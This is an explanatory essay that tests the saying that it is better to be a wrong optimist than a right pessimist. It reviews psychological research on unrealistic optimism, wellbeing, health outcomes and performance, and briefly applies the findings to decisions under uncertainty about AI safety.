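# The unequal costs of optimism and pessimism about uncertain technology

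## What does it mean to say that it is better to be a mistaken optimist?

Optimism is the tendency to expect good outcomes, or to dwell on the good side of a situation, and pessimism is the reverse. According to a popular saying, it is better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, ended an interview with a version of this saying at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026), he encouraged everyone to be "optimistic and excited about the future" and added that, for "quality of life", it is better to err as an optimist than to be right as a pessimist.

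Musk limited the claim to quality of life, so read narrowly, it concerns how pleasant life is for someone with a given outlook. It becomes a much larger claim if it is taken as advice on what to build and what risks to run. In the transcript that the World Economic Forum published, he also says that "we need to be very careful with AI", that nobody wants to end up in a *Terminator* film, and that his forecast of abundance belongs to a "benign scenario".

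The technology site Gizmodo replied in *Elon Musk Isn’t an Optimist, He’s a Salesman*. It argued first that Musk's own conduct does not fit the remark. He wrote in November 2025 that Western civilisation is "doomed" without hard measures, and he warned about AI for years. In 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause in AI work while he was hiring staff for xAI. Gizmodo also argued that the saying gives him an excuse for promising too much, for example on self-driving cars and trips to Mars. Neither argument shows that the saying is false. The second has some force beyond Musk's case, though, because someone who attributes a failed forecast to optimism is asking listeners to admire his attitude when they should be checking his record.

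CleanTechnica (2026), a news site on clean energy, asked about the remark, "Right for whom?" One person may hold an outlook while others live with its results.

### Four cases and a missing person

Suppose someone must decide whether to go ahead with something that may be dangerous. An optimist goes ahead and a pessimist holds back. Suppose also that holding back averts the danger. There are four cases.

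| | The danger is real | The danger is absent, or smaller than feared |
|---|---|---|
| The optimist goes ahead | Missed warning: the harm falls on everyone exposed to it, including people who had no say. | The optimist is right: people enjoy the gains and nobody pays for precautions. |
| The pessimist holds back | The pessimist is right: those who hold back pay for precautions and some people forgo gains, but everyone exposed escapes the harm. | False alarm: those who hold back pay for precautions they did not need, and people who would have gained go without. |

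A missed warning means going ahead despite a real danger, like a driver who ignores a grinding noise in the brakes. A false alarm means holding back, or taking costly precautions, because of a danger that did not exist or was smaller than feared, like a family that cancels a holiday for a storm that passes out at sea. *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* describes the same two errors in health, where people who underestimate a risk may fail to prevent avoidable harm and people who overestimate it lose probable gains.

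Musk's wrong optimist and right pessimist both belong in the column where the danger is real, and there the pessimist avoids the harm. The optimist comes out ahead only if his happier state of mind outweighs the harm or his outlook doesn't affect whether the harm occurs. The second case is fairly common. A patient waiting for a biopsy result cannot change it, so a week of dread does no good. The saying suits that patient, but it is bad advice for one who is still deciding whether to have the biopsy.

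Much of the saying's appeal comes from cases where pessimists are wrong and forgo good things for no reason. That is a fair complaint against those pessimists, but the pessimist in Musk's saying is right. It can also be hard to tell afterwards which pessimists were right, because when a precaution prevents a disaster, the people who took the precaution can look as if they had raised a false alarm.

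The saying also leaves out the calibrated person, whose stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on each of fifty days is well calibrated on those days if it rains on about ten of them. It makes little sense to call her right or wrong on any single day. Her forecast also doesn't determine what anyone should do. A bride planning an outdoor wedding may hire a tent at 20% without being pessimistic about the weather, because a soaked wedding would be much worse than an unneeded tent. (The action threshold is how likely a disaster must be before holding back is the better choice.) Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, not from a single event that happens once or never, and this limit matters for new technologies.

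### Optimistic and unrealistic

Psychologists use "optimism" for two different things. Dispositional optimism is a general tendency to expect good things. A man with this tendency might move to a new city and assume he will find friends there. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, usually with the Life Orientation Test-Revised, which asks people how much they agree with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best". Nobody checks the answers against what later happens. Wilson and VanderWeele (2024) add in *Rational Optimism* that the answers don't show whether people have good reasons for their expectations. A healthy person with savings and a loving family may have both a high score and accurate expectations.

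The questionnaire has separate scales for optimism and pessimism, and researchers still disagree about whether to combine them into one score, according to *Temporal stability of optimism and pessimism (LOT-R) over 6 years*. The optimist and the pessimist in the saying may therefore not be opposites.

Unrealistic optimism is expecting a better outcome than the evidence supports, or than later occurs. In *What is unrealistic optimism?*, Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017) distinguish an absolute form from a comparative one. A gambler who overestimates his odds of winning is optimistic in absolute terms. A smoker who wrongly thinks she is less likely than other people to get cancer is optimistic in comparative terms. Someone can be optimistic in comparative terms and pessimistic in absolute terms, as when a woman thinks her risk of breast cancer is lower than other women's but still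 puts it higher than a risk calculator would. Unrealistic pessimism is the same error in the other direction, as when a nervous passenger expects the plane to crash.

A belief can come true even if the person had no good reason to hold it, as when a gambler is sure of his number and wins. Jefferson (2017) considers whether an optimistic belief is false a less pressing question than whether the person had grounds for it at the time. By that standard the saying is a poor way to classify people, because "right" and "wrong" in it refer to how things turned out, which depends partly on luck.

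Researchers disagree about how common unrealistic optimism is. Jefferson and colleagues count it as an error when 70% of people think themselves less likely to divorce than the average person, arguing that they cannot all be correct, but they can be if a minority carries most of the risk. Suppose 30 people in 100 face an 80% chance of divorce and the other 70 face a 20% chance. The average chance is 38%, and 70 people are right to put themselves below it. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) ran five studies that controlled for statistical artefacts in such comparisons and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

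Experiments on how people revise their beliefs give the idea better support. Participants estimate their own risk of some misfortune, learn how common it is, and then estimate again. They tend to shift further after good news than after bad. One weakness of the method is that experimenters may count a figure as good news when the participant sees it as bad. Suppose a man puts his own risk of a heart attack at 35% because of his family history, and the average risk at 25%. If he learns that the average is 30%, the figure is lower than his own estimated risk, but it also means heart attacks are more common than he thought. Jefferson and colleagues report that people still shifted further after good news when experimenters first asked them to estimate the average.

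### Forecast, mood and resolve

A person who says "I'm optimistic" may be making a forecast, describing a mood or expressing a resolve to act. When a patient with a serious illness says "I will probably recover", that is a forecast, and evidence can show that it is too hopeful. The patient's good spirits are a mood, which doesn't imply any probability of recovery. "I will do every exercise the physiotherapist sets" is a resolve, and it may improve the patient's chances.

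Wilson and VanderWeele describe a further attitude, close to the mood, in which a person attends to the good side of a situation without predicting anything. Their example is a patient who correctly believes the chance of beating a disease is 20% and takes comfort that it is not 5%. If optimists get much of their comfort this way, they do not always have to choose between being comforted and being right.

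In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer contrasts the complacent optimism of a child waiting for presents with that of a child planning a treehouse, who thinks something good will come if she finds wood and nails and persuades some friends to help. Romer was writing about climate policy, and his optimism depended on governments changing the incentives for innovators. Wilson and VanderWeele use "agentive optimism" for an expectation that rests on one's own commitment to effort, and they accept that it can be rational. But the commitment must be both real and sufficient for the task. Even a real commitment to trying very hard does not make it rational to expect to climb Everest without supplies.

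The philosopher Owen Flanagan has suggested that unrealistic optimism may simply be hope. People who tell researchers that they will never divorce may be expressing a hope, which requires only that the outcome be possible. Jefferson and colleagues reply that people act on such statements as they act on beliefs. Some assume they will stay well and buy no health insurance. Whatever they call the attitude, they are using it as a forecast, so it is fair to judge its accuracy.

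### Expecting AI to be powerful and expecting it to be safe

Calling someone an optimist also requires saying what they are optimistic about. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* cites research which found that people can be unrealistically optimistic about some future events and pessimistic about others. With AI, people often confuse forecasts about capability, meaning how much AI systems will be able to do, with forecasts about safety, meaning whether very capable systems will leave people unharmed and in control. Musk, who said at Davos that AI might outdo any human by the end of the year, was confident about capability and hopeful about safety. A sceptic who thinks that AI will stay weak is pessimistic about capability, and so has little reason to fear a takeover.

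Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect researchers to eventually build superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human. They have very low expectations of its safety, because current methods give people very little ability to choose what such a system would steer towards. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website, responds to the charge that this view reflects a gloomy disposition. In it, they call themselves realists and say they are more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and less worried than most about nuclear war. They also think that humanity can still stop in time, and that with much longer to prepare it might build superintelligence safely.

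The label "realist" proves little, since nearly everyone would apply it to themselves. The list of technologies that Yudkowsky and Soares are enthusiastic about is more useful. It counts against the idea that their view of AI came from a general gloom about technology, though it cannot show that the view is correct. To illustrate their argument for that view, they imagine a prediction that in two hundred years exactly eight whales will exist, all purple. People could invent hundreds of stories in which this comes true, but it would remain very unlikely because it is so specific. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good future under superintelligence is a similarly narrow target. Calling them pessimists does not answer that premise. A critic has to dispute it, for instance by arguing that developers can aim better than they suppose.

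They also write that a reader who puts the odds that superintelligence would kill everyone at fifty-fifty already has ample reason to support an aggressive international response. Someone far more hopeful than they are could therefore support the same policy.

### Who lives with the results

A person's outlook affects how they feel, how hard they try and what they decide. *Optimistic Attributional Style as a Predictor of Well-Being* describes research in which dispositional optimists are happier than pessimists, and a theory that optimists exert effort where pessimists give up. These effects fall mainly on the person who holds the outlook, though a gloomy manager can demoralize a whole office. Decisions are more likely to affect other people. *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias* notes that believing oneself luckier than others can keep wellbeing high but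 also make a person reckless, which may harm others.

The English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford described such a case in 1877. A shipowner has doubts about an emigrant ship but talks himself out of them and lets it sail. He collects the insurance when it sinks in mid-ocean with the passengers aboard. Clifford accepted that the owner was sincere but still held him guilty, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The passengers risked their lives on the voyage, while the owner stood to gain a lot and lose little. Some evolutionary psychologists expect overconfidence to benefit people in the owner's position, though Jefferson disputes this theory on the evidence.

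The American philosopher William James defended religious faith against Clifford's demand for sufficient evidence. In a passage quoted in Lee's *James on Religious Belief*, he asked what proof there was that "dupery through hope" is so much worse than being duped by fear. This is close to Musk's remark, and James had a good case for it. But he was speaking of his own "sole chance in life of getting upon the winning side", which was his to risk. Clifford's shipowner risked other people's lives. An AI developer who releases a system on a hopeful guess about its safety does too, and if the worst fears about AI are right, everyone will die, including the developer.

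## Are optimists happier and healthier, even when they are wrong?

Musk's remark was about the optimist's own quality of life, and psychologists have argued over a similar claim for decades. For much of the twentieth century, most of them held that a healthy mind sees itself and the world accurately. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, reviewed many experiments and argued instead that ordinary, well-adjusted people see things as better than they are, and that this helps them.

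### Positive illusions

Taylor and Brown described three "positive illusions". People think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about their future. They feel more in control of a dice game, for example, when they throw the dice themselves. Taylor and Brown paraphrased this optimism as "The future will be great, especially for me." Most people think they are more likely than their peers to enjoy their first job or have a gifted child, and less likely to have a car accident.

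To find out whether the illusions help, Taylor and Brown looked at three signs of mental health: happiness, the ability to care for others, and the capacity for creative and productive work. They left out accurate self-perception because including it would have settled the question in advance. Happy people did tend to have higher opinions of themselves, more confidence in their control over events and more optimistic expectations. Many women with breast cancer believed they could personally keep the disease from coming back, even when it was likely to return, and those who believed this had adjusted better to their illness. Taylor and Brown suspected that illusions are most useful in this kind of adversity.

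They conceded that the evidence linking illusions to mood was "largely correlational", so happiness might produce the illusions. They cited an experiment that gives some support to their view that illusions improve mood. The experimenters made people succeed or fail at a task, then led them to attribute the result either to themselves or to the task. People who took credit for success and blamed the task for failure ended up in a better mood. But the experiment tested how people explain a result they already have, and it measured their mood shortly afterwards, so it provides little evidence about whether years of expecting too much make people happier.

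Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, questioned both the logic and the evidence of the theory that positive illusions improve mental health. Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* that these critics had concentrated on three pages about how common illusions are, when the argument that illusions help came in the next section. Taylor and Brown were right to separate the two claims, since a habit can be common among healthy people without making them healthy. Most healthy adults drink coffee, for example, which does not show that coffee keeps them healthy. The claim that illusions are common is also less secure than it looks. Much of the evidence for it is that most people rate themselves better off than average, but, as with divorce, most of them can be right.

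Later work gave the theory some support. Taylor (2003) used several measures of self-enhancement, the habit of seeing oneself in a flattering light, and had multiple judges assess people's mental health. Self-enhancers did better on several indicators. This finding bears only indirectly on optimism, because people can overrate their charm and still forecast their future accurately.

### Good reasons to expect good things

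The many studies of dispositional optimism generally find that optimists are happier. But the questionnaire they use doesn't separate mistaken optimists from accurate ones, so these studies cannot show that mistaken optimism is good for anyone. A secure job and close friends can make a person both hopeful and happy.

Optimists tend to have other advantages. *Socioeconomic, Behavioural, and Social Health Correlates of Optimism and Pessimism* reports that, among older adults living in the community, those who were more educated, more physically active and less lonely were both more optimistic and less pessimistic. Those with higher incomes were less pessimistic. Researchers can adjust their results for income and education, but not for every reason a person may have to be hopeful.

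A better test compares people whose lives turned out equally well but who had expected different things. Researchers need to record what people expect and later record what happened. They need to do this many times, because a single bad forecast may reflect bad luck.

### Eighteen years of household finances

De Meza and Dawson (2020), in *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, ran a test of this kind with the British Household Panel Survey, a yearly survey of the same people from 1991 to 2009. They used the 1,601 people who took part in all 18 waves and answered the relevant questions. Each year, participants said whether they were financially better off, worse off or about the same as a year before, and which of these they expected to be a year later.

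De Meza and Dawson scored "better off" as +1, "worse off" as −1 and "about the same" as 0. They averaged each person's expectations and outcomes over the years, then subtracted the average outcome from the average expectation. Suppose a man expects to be better off every year, but his finances improve in half the years and stay level in the rest. His average expectation is 1 and his average outcome is 0.5, so his error is +0.5 and he is an unrealistic optimist. A woman who correctly expects her finances to stay level every year has an error of zero, even if she sounds pessimistic.

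The researchers measured wellbeing with a question about life satisfaction, answered on a seven-point scale, and with the General Health Questionnaire, whose 12 questions give a score for psychological distress from 0 to 36. They adjusted for age, sex, marriage, children, work, education, housing, income, smoking and region.

People with the most accurate expectations about their finances had the highest well-being, or nearly the highest. Compared with realists, the most pessimistic people had 21.8% lower life satisfaction and 37.2% higher distress, while the most optimistic had 13.5% lower satisfaction and 11.8% higher distress. These percentages are for the two ends of a fitted curve, which represent people who expected to be worse off in every survey, or better off in every survey, when their finances stayed level on average. Smaller errors were associated with smaller losses in well-being.

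The simpler of their two equations shows the shape of the curve. Leaving out the adjustments, it is:

life satisfaction = constant + 0.09 × error − 0.54 × error² + 0.54 × outcome

The squared term lowers satisfaction for errors in either direction, but the small positive term moves the peak slightly to the optimistic side. Satisfaction is highest at an error of 0.09 ÷ (2 × 0.54), or about 0.08. Distress is lowest at about 0.27, which is roughly what someone would score who was one step too hopeful in one year out of four and accurate in the others. This is close to the "optimal margin of illusion" that Baumeister (1989) had proposed on other grounds, in which people see things as slightly better than they are and so get the pleasure of an illusion without the risks of acting on a large one. However, de Meza and Dawson could not rule out that complete accuracy is best for life satisfaction,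 because the peak was so close to zero.

The results give Musk's saying some support. An optimistic error of one full point was associated with 8.9% more distress, while a pessimistic error of the same size was associated with 30.2% more.

But the saying compares a wrong optimist with a right pessimist. The coefficients in de Meza and Dawson's fuller equation, which lets the effect of expectations depend on outcomes, give a rough estimate for that case. Suppose three people's finances got worse in half the years and stayed level in the rest. The first person, a pessimist who was right, expected exactly this. The second was mildly too hopeful and expected to stay level every year. The third was badly wrong, expecting to be better off in half the years and level in the others. On a seven-point scale, the third person's life satisfaction is about 0.2 points lower than the first's, and the second's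 is about 0.13 points higher than the first's. Distress follows the same order. This suggests that when things go badly, people who were a little too hopeful are better off than those who expected the trouble, while people who were far too hopeful are worse off. However, the differences are small, and an estimate for such a long run of bad years is uncertain.

### Why mistaken expectations might hurt

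De Meza and Dawson offer three explanations. One is that people enjoy looking forward to good things and suffer while they wait for bad ones, which favours the optimist. In one experiment they cite, just being told that an electric shock was coming made people miserable.

Optimists are more easily disappointed, because people judge a result partly by what they expected. A pay rise of £1,000 pleases someone who expected nothing but annoys someone who expected £3,000. In one study, the most confident basketball players enjoyed their successful shots less and felt worse about their misses. People also generally feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so the disappointment of doing worse than expected may be stronger than the pleasure of doing better.

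A third explanation is that people with mistaken expectations make bad plans. A couple counting on a pay rise may take on a mortgage they cannot afford, and one expecting the worst may turn down a good job in another city. In the same British survey, financial optimists were also more likely to smoke, perhaps because they underestimated the risks of smoking too.

The survey data cannot show how much each of these factors matters, but the factors help to explain why other studies reached different conclusions. In one study, students predicted an exam result just before seeing it. The pain of disappointment outweighed the comfort of having hoped for a better result, which suggests that it is better to be a pessimist. De Meza and Dawson point out that the optimists had no time to enjoy their expectations. If the researchers had questioned the students a month earlier, they might have found that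 the optimists were sleeping better.

### How far to trust the result

The study covers only money. Someone who is too hopeful about a salary may be realistic about marriage or illness, and de Meza and Dawson knew of no comparable data on other parts of life. People also reported their own outcomes by choosing one of three answers, none of which gave an amount, so a woman who expected to be slightly better off and then inherited a house would count as accurate. Other researchers found that the answers match changes in people's reported incomes, which suggests that they are right about the direction of the changes, though they don't measure the size.

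A harder problem is that the study compares different people, without making anyone more optimistic to test the effect. De Meza and Dawson considered whether happiness makes people optimistic, but in that case wellbeing should keep rising with optimism, and beyond a certain point it fell. They also found no sign that people forecast more accurately when their own wellbeing improved, and adjusting for personality did not change the pattern. Something they did not measure could still explain it. For instance, people with chaotic lives may be unhappy and also find it hard to predict their own finances.

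Because the comparison holds outcomes equal, it also leaves out any increase in earnings that optimism causes, perhaps by making people try harder. De Meza and Dawson accept that if optimism does raise earnings, only their conclusion about pessimists would be safe.

### Heart disease and death

*Association of Optimism With Cardiovascular Events and All-Cause Mortality* (Rozanski, Bavishi and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies that together followed 229,391 people for an average of about 14 years and recorded who fell ill or died. Most of the studies compared the most optimistic group with the least optimistic one.

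Compared with otherwise similar people in the least optimistic group, the most optimistic had a 35% lower risk of cardiovascular events such as strokes, heart attacks and deaths from heart disease (relative risk 0.65). Their risk of death from any cause was 14% lower (relative risk 0.86).

These figures are probably a little too favourable. Rozanski and colleagues found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. When they estimated the missing results statistically, the relative risks rose to 0.77 for cardiovascular events and 0.90 for death. Results also varied a great deal between studies, especially for cardiovascular events.

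An obvious worry is that low optimism is just depression by another name. That seems not to explain the result, since studies that adjusted for depression found about the same association as those that did not. In the largest study, the Women's Health Initiative, which followed 97,253 women for eight years, the most optimistic quarter still had a 14% lower death rate after the researchers took psychological distress into account, according to *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?*

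The association between optimism and cardiovascular events was weaker in studies that adjusted for physical activity, at 0.73 against 0.56 in those that did not. Optimism may lead people to exercise, which protects their hearts. Or good health may make people more optimistic and also make exercise easier for them. These explanations are hard to distinguish using observational studies of this kind.

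### Avoiding pessimism may matter more

Three of the mortality studies in the meta-analysis measured pessimism, and Rozanski and colleagues inverted those results and counted them as results about optimism. That is reasonable if optimism and pessimism are opposite ends of one scale. Whitfield, Zhu and colleagues tested that assumption in *Pessimism is associated with greater all-cause and cardiovascular mortality* (2020).

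The participants were Australian twins over 50 who had filled in the Life Orientation Test between 1993 and 1995. Of the 2,978 people with usable scores, 1,068 had died by late 2017. The correlation between optimism and pessimism scores was only −0.18, so people who agreed with the hopeful statements were only slightly more likely to reject the gloomy ones. Older people scored higher on both optimism and pessimism.

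The table gives hazard ratios, which compare death rates. A ratio of 1.134 means the death rate was 13.4% higher for each standard deviation of extra pessimism. A person one standard deviation above average is more pessimistic than roughly five people in six. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no association.

| Score | Death from any cause | Cardiovascular death | Death from cancer |
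|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | 1.134 (1.065–1.207) | 1.196 (1.045–1.368) | 1.031 (0.921–1.153) |
| Optimism | 0.975 (0.913–1.042) | 0.928 (0.811–1.061) | 1.063 (0.937–1.205) |
| Combined optimism score | 0.912 (0.855–0.973) | 0.858 (0.752–0.980) | 1.018 (0.903–1.148) |

Pessimists died earlier, but the study did not detect any longer life among optimists. The median age at death was 88.3 in the most pessimistic quarter and 90.1 in the least pessimistic. As the bottom row shows, a researcher who merged the optimism and pessimism scores, as most earlier studies had, would have concluded from the same twins that optimism protects people.

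The twin study and the meta-analysis therefore conflict less than they seem to. The meta-analysis also appears to include an earlier study of the same twins, so the two are not fully independent.

Other studies also link health more closely to pessimism than to optimism. Whitfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study that linked heart disease to pessimism but not to optimism. Michael Scheier, one of the psychologists who devised the questionnaire, and his colleagues found that the absence of pessimism predicted physical health better than the presence of optimism did, according to *How dispositional optimism–pessimism relates to early adolescents’ emotional maladjustment during COVID-19?* In *Optimism measured pre-operatively is associated with reduced pain intensity*, heart-bypass patients who scored high on pessimism before surgery reported more symptoms six to eight weeks after it. Their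 optimism scores did not predict symptoms, and neither score on its own predicted pain.

Whitfield and colleagues think that pessimism shortens lives. They argue that illness does not explain the link, because cancer should make people as pessimistic as heart disease does, yet pessimism did not predict cancer deaths. But heart disease can trouble people for decades before it kills them, while many of the cancers that killed participants ten or twenty years later would not have caused symptoms when they filled in the questionnaire. Early heart trouble could therefore have produced both the pessimism and the later deaths.

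If this is right, people can get the benefit without becoming optimists. Someone who expects neither great success nor disaster would do as well as an optimist.

None of these studies checked whether the pessimists were wrong. The questionnaire includes the statement "If something can go wrong for me, it will", which has been true of some people for most of their lives. Poverty or a bad back may give someone good reason to be pessimistic and also shorten their life.

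### When optimism about a danger is itself dangerous

Studies of unrealistic optimism, which do concern mistaken beliefs, link it to health risks. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* summarises several. Smokers who underestimated their risk of cancer were less likely to quit than smokers who judged it accurately. College students who were unrealistically optimistic about alcohol had more alcohol-related problems over the following 18 months. Unrealistically optimistic women were less likely to get mammograms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Texans who thought themselves unlikely to catch the virus felt less stressed and depressed, but took more long trips and went to more gatherings.

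The Texans got the better mood described in the saying, but also a greater chance of infection. By contrast, a week after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, students in Poland thought they were more likely than other people to get radiation sickness, which could not have been true of all of them. *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias* notes that these unrealistic pessimists did much more to protect themselves, for instance by staying indoors and drinking an iodine solution. They were probably also more anxious. Californians were similarly pessimistic about natural disasters just after an earthquake in 1989, but within three months they again thought disasters were more likely to happen to other people.

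A hopeful temperament can thus help a person while a mistaken belief about a particular danger harms him. A cheerful smoker may cope well with stress and still die of lung cancer because he kept smoking, thinking it would not happen to him.

### Are depressed people more realistic?

In arguing that illusions are good for people, Taylor and Brown relied on depressive realism, the idea that depressed people see the world more accurately. If they do, it is easier to believe that happiness depends on illusions.

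The idea comes from experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) describes the set-up. Students could press a button or not, and then a light either came on or did not. The button had no effect. Afterwards the students judged how much control they had had. Mildly depressed students were better at recognising that they had none, while the others thought they had some.

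Blanco and colleagues suspected that the depressed students had pressed the button less often. In their version, students could press the space bar to try to make a flash return on a screen. The program fixed the timing in advance, so the flash returned quickly in 38 of 50 trials whether or not the student pressed. A student who presses on 45 trials will see about 34 quick returns after pressing, and has only five trials without a press for comparison. A student who presses on 25 will see about 19 quick returns with a press and 19 without, and can work out that pressing makes no difference.

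Among 49 students, those with more depressive symptoms did claim less control, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. They also pressed the button less. Once Blanco and colleagues accounted for how often the students pressed, symptoms barely predicted how much control they claimed. In a second study with 198 people, instructions led some participants to press less often, and mood then no longer predicted how much control people thought they had. The depressed students seem to have been more accurate because they were more passive, which happened to be a good way to learn about this button. If a button does work, someone who rarely presses it might never find out.

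More recent evidence casts doubt on whether the effect exists. In 2022 Amelia Dev and colleagues reported a preregistered test, meaning that they had committed to a method before collecting the data. The test involved 246 online workers and 134 students (Neuroscience News, *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*). They found no association between depressive symptoms and people's judgements of their control (Bownds, 2022, *Sadder but Wiser?*). Don Moore, one of the researchers, said that the idea that depressed people are more realistic has wide appeal but "the evidence just isn't there to sustain it" (The Medical Republic, *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic*).

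One critic of the new study objected that Dev and colleagues had repeated only the second of the four 1979 experiments, the one with the least robust findings. In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, she also says that depressive realism appears only under certain conditions, but agrees that it "simply isn’t true" that depressed people perceive the world more accurately in general. Both sides therefore reject the popular idea that gloom is a sign of insight. A pessimist's misery is not a reason to trust or dismiss his forecast about AI.

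### Hope for oneself and despair for the country

Nearly all of this research concerns people's own lives. In De Meza and Dawson's survey, people predicted what their own situation would be in a year. The items in the optimism questionnaire are about "my future" and things going wrong "for me". Someone who expects AI to damage society could still score as a strong optimist on every item.

The psychologist Tali Sharot has found that people are typically optimistic about their own prospects and pessimistic about their country's. This combination isn't permanent. Taylor and Brown cite surveys from the 1960s in which most Americans were hopeful about the future generally. The two outlooks can be consistent, since a man may expect his country's politics to get worse and still have good reason to look forward to his retirement. Gloom about society therefore need not spoil a person's life. More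 than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in August 2023 that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but many of them may have been quite content with their own prospects.

None of these studies examined whether worry about AI lowers wellbeing. De Meza and Dawson's three explanations suggest where the answer might differ from the one for household finances. Anticipation should matter at least as much for AI. A woman who believes AI will probably kill her children may dread this for years, whether or not she is right, while a neighbour who expects AI to cure cancer may look forward to it for just as long.

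Disappointment should matter less for long-range forecasts. People learn every year whether their finances have improved, but a forecast about AI in 2050 may go uncorrected for decades. If everyone dies, the optimists may die before they can be disappointed. So as far as feelings are concerned, the saying is most plausible for distant disasters, including those where a mistake would do the most harm.

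Optimists and pessimists can both plan badly. Someone who is sure that AI will make everyone rich and someone who is sure that it will kill everyone both have reason to stop paying into a pension, because neither expects to need one. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, both will be poor in old age, even if the optimist was happier in the meantime.

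## Does expecting a good outcome make people act more effectively?

De Meza and Dawson's survey left open whether optimism improves people's results. Many people think it does, because someone who expects to succeed will try harder. William James wrote in 1882 that it is wise to believe what one desires, since the belief helps to bring it about. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, quote his remark and then test in experiments whether such a belief has this effect, which is a separate question from whether the belief is justified.

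### Advice for deciding and for carrying out

Most people recommend optimism to others. Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008), in *Prescribed Optimism*, asked 383 people to imagine someone making an investment, applying for an academic award, facing surgery or giving a dinner party. A third of them said what kind of prediction would be best for this person to make, on a scale from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). Their average answer was +1.12, and the most common was +2, which they chose nearly twice as often as "accurate".

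The other participants said what the person in the story, or they themselves, would actually predict, and the average was +0.82 in both cases. Participants therefore thought that predictions were already too optimistic to be accurate and that they should be even more optimistic. Even the 22 advisers who scored as pessimists on the Life Orientation Test recommended optimism.

The average recommendation was about +0.8 before the person committed to a course of action and about +1.4 afterwards. It was also higher when the person could influence the result. Armor and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether the advice was good.

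Tenney and colleagues suspected that people recommend optimism because they think it improves performance. If so, people should recommend accuracy to someone still making a decision. The earlier stories had not clearly separated the decision from the performance that followed. A patient choosing between surgery and another treatment faces a long recovery either way, so participants who wanted him to be optimistic may have been thinking of the recovery.

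The new experiment tested the two situations separately. Eighty people read stories such as one about Jane, who has invested in a business with a 65% chance of success, and said what she should believe her chances were. In one version of the question, Jane needs motivation to work hard. In the other, she has to make important decisions based on her chances, such as how to plan the rest of her finances. When the person in the story needed motivation, participants recommended a figure that averaged 8.2 percentage points above the true chance. When the person had decisions to make, the figure was only 1.9 points above it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Another 83 people answered the same questions using their own estimates of the true chance, and their recommendations averaged 12.8 and 2.6 points above those estimates.

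People want someone making a decision to know the real odds, but they want someone carrying it out to be more confident than the odds support. A climber choosing whether to set out needs an accurate weather forecast, but once she is on a narrow ridge, confidence may steady her feet. In practice, deciding and acting often overlap. The climber must keep deciding whether to turn back, and a company building a product must still decide whether to release it. Someone who adopts an overly optimistic estimate for motivation may go on using it for those decisions.

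People who recommend optimism may not be recommending that anyone overestimate the chance of success. Miller, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, gave three of the same stories to 331 American students. Half the students answered the original question about optimism and pessimism, and 53% of their answers favoured optimism. The other half said whether the person should underestimate, accurately estimate or overestimate the chance of success. Only 20% of their answers favoured overestimating, and the average leaned slightly towards underestimating.

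In a later study of 208 students, the same participants recommended both feeling optimistic and making estimates slightly below the truth. They seem to have wanted the optimistic mood without the mistaken forecast. However, the people in the study's stories had little or no control over the outcome, so the results apply less to someone whose work can still affect it.

### Does optimism improve performance?

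Before testing whether optimism helps, Tenney and colleagues asked 305 people to judge from stories how much it would. In each story, the chance of success was 70% according to the best information, but the main character believed it was 85%, 70% or 55%. When she could influence the outcome, participants thought that optimism would raise her real chance by 3.4 percentage points and that pessimism would lower it by 9.7. When she had little influence, for instance as a silent investor, they thought optimism would add only half a point.

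Tenney and colleagues think this suggests that people expect optimism to work through effort rather than by magic. This interpretation does not explain why participants also thought that a character with little influence would lose 6.5 points by being pessimistic. Some may have read her doubts as a hint that the business was in trouble.

Confident people often do well because they are good at the task, so the researchers had to change people's confidence without changing their ability. In the first of these tests, 102 people practised guessing the ages of strangers in photographs. The researchers then randomly told each person that they would probably get either 70% or 30% of the real test right. Those told 70% expected to get 66% right, and those told 30% expected to get 44%. They actually got 42.7% and 39.4% right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

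Another 48 people predicted these scores. They knew that the feedback was random, and they could win money by being accurate. They expected the optimistic group to get 60.7% and the pessimistic group 46.5%.

The researchers ran similar tests with maths problems and with *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search a crowded picture for one character. The last column shows the advantage observers expected the optimists to have.

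| Test | People in the two groups | Optimistic group's score | Pessimistic group's score | Advantage observers expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 102 | 42.7% | 39.4% | 14.2 points |
| Maths, online | 203 | 45.3% | 44.0% | 12.4 points |
| Maths, in person | 109 | 54.4% | 54.0% | 28.9 points |
| Maths, online, second test | 196 | 38.4% | 45.0% | 14.6 points |
| Waldo puzzles | 310 | 5.57 of 12 | 5.29 of 12 | 2.06 puzzles |

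In the second online maths test, the pessimists did better, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took practice scores into account. The pessimists probably just happened to be better at maths.

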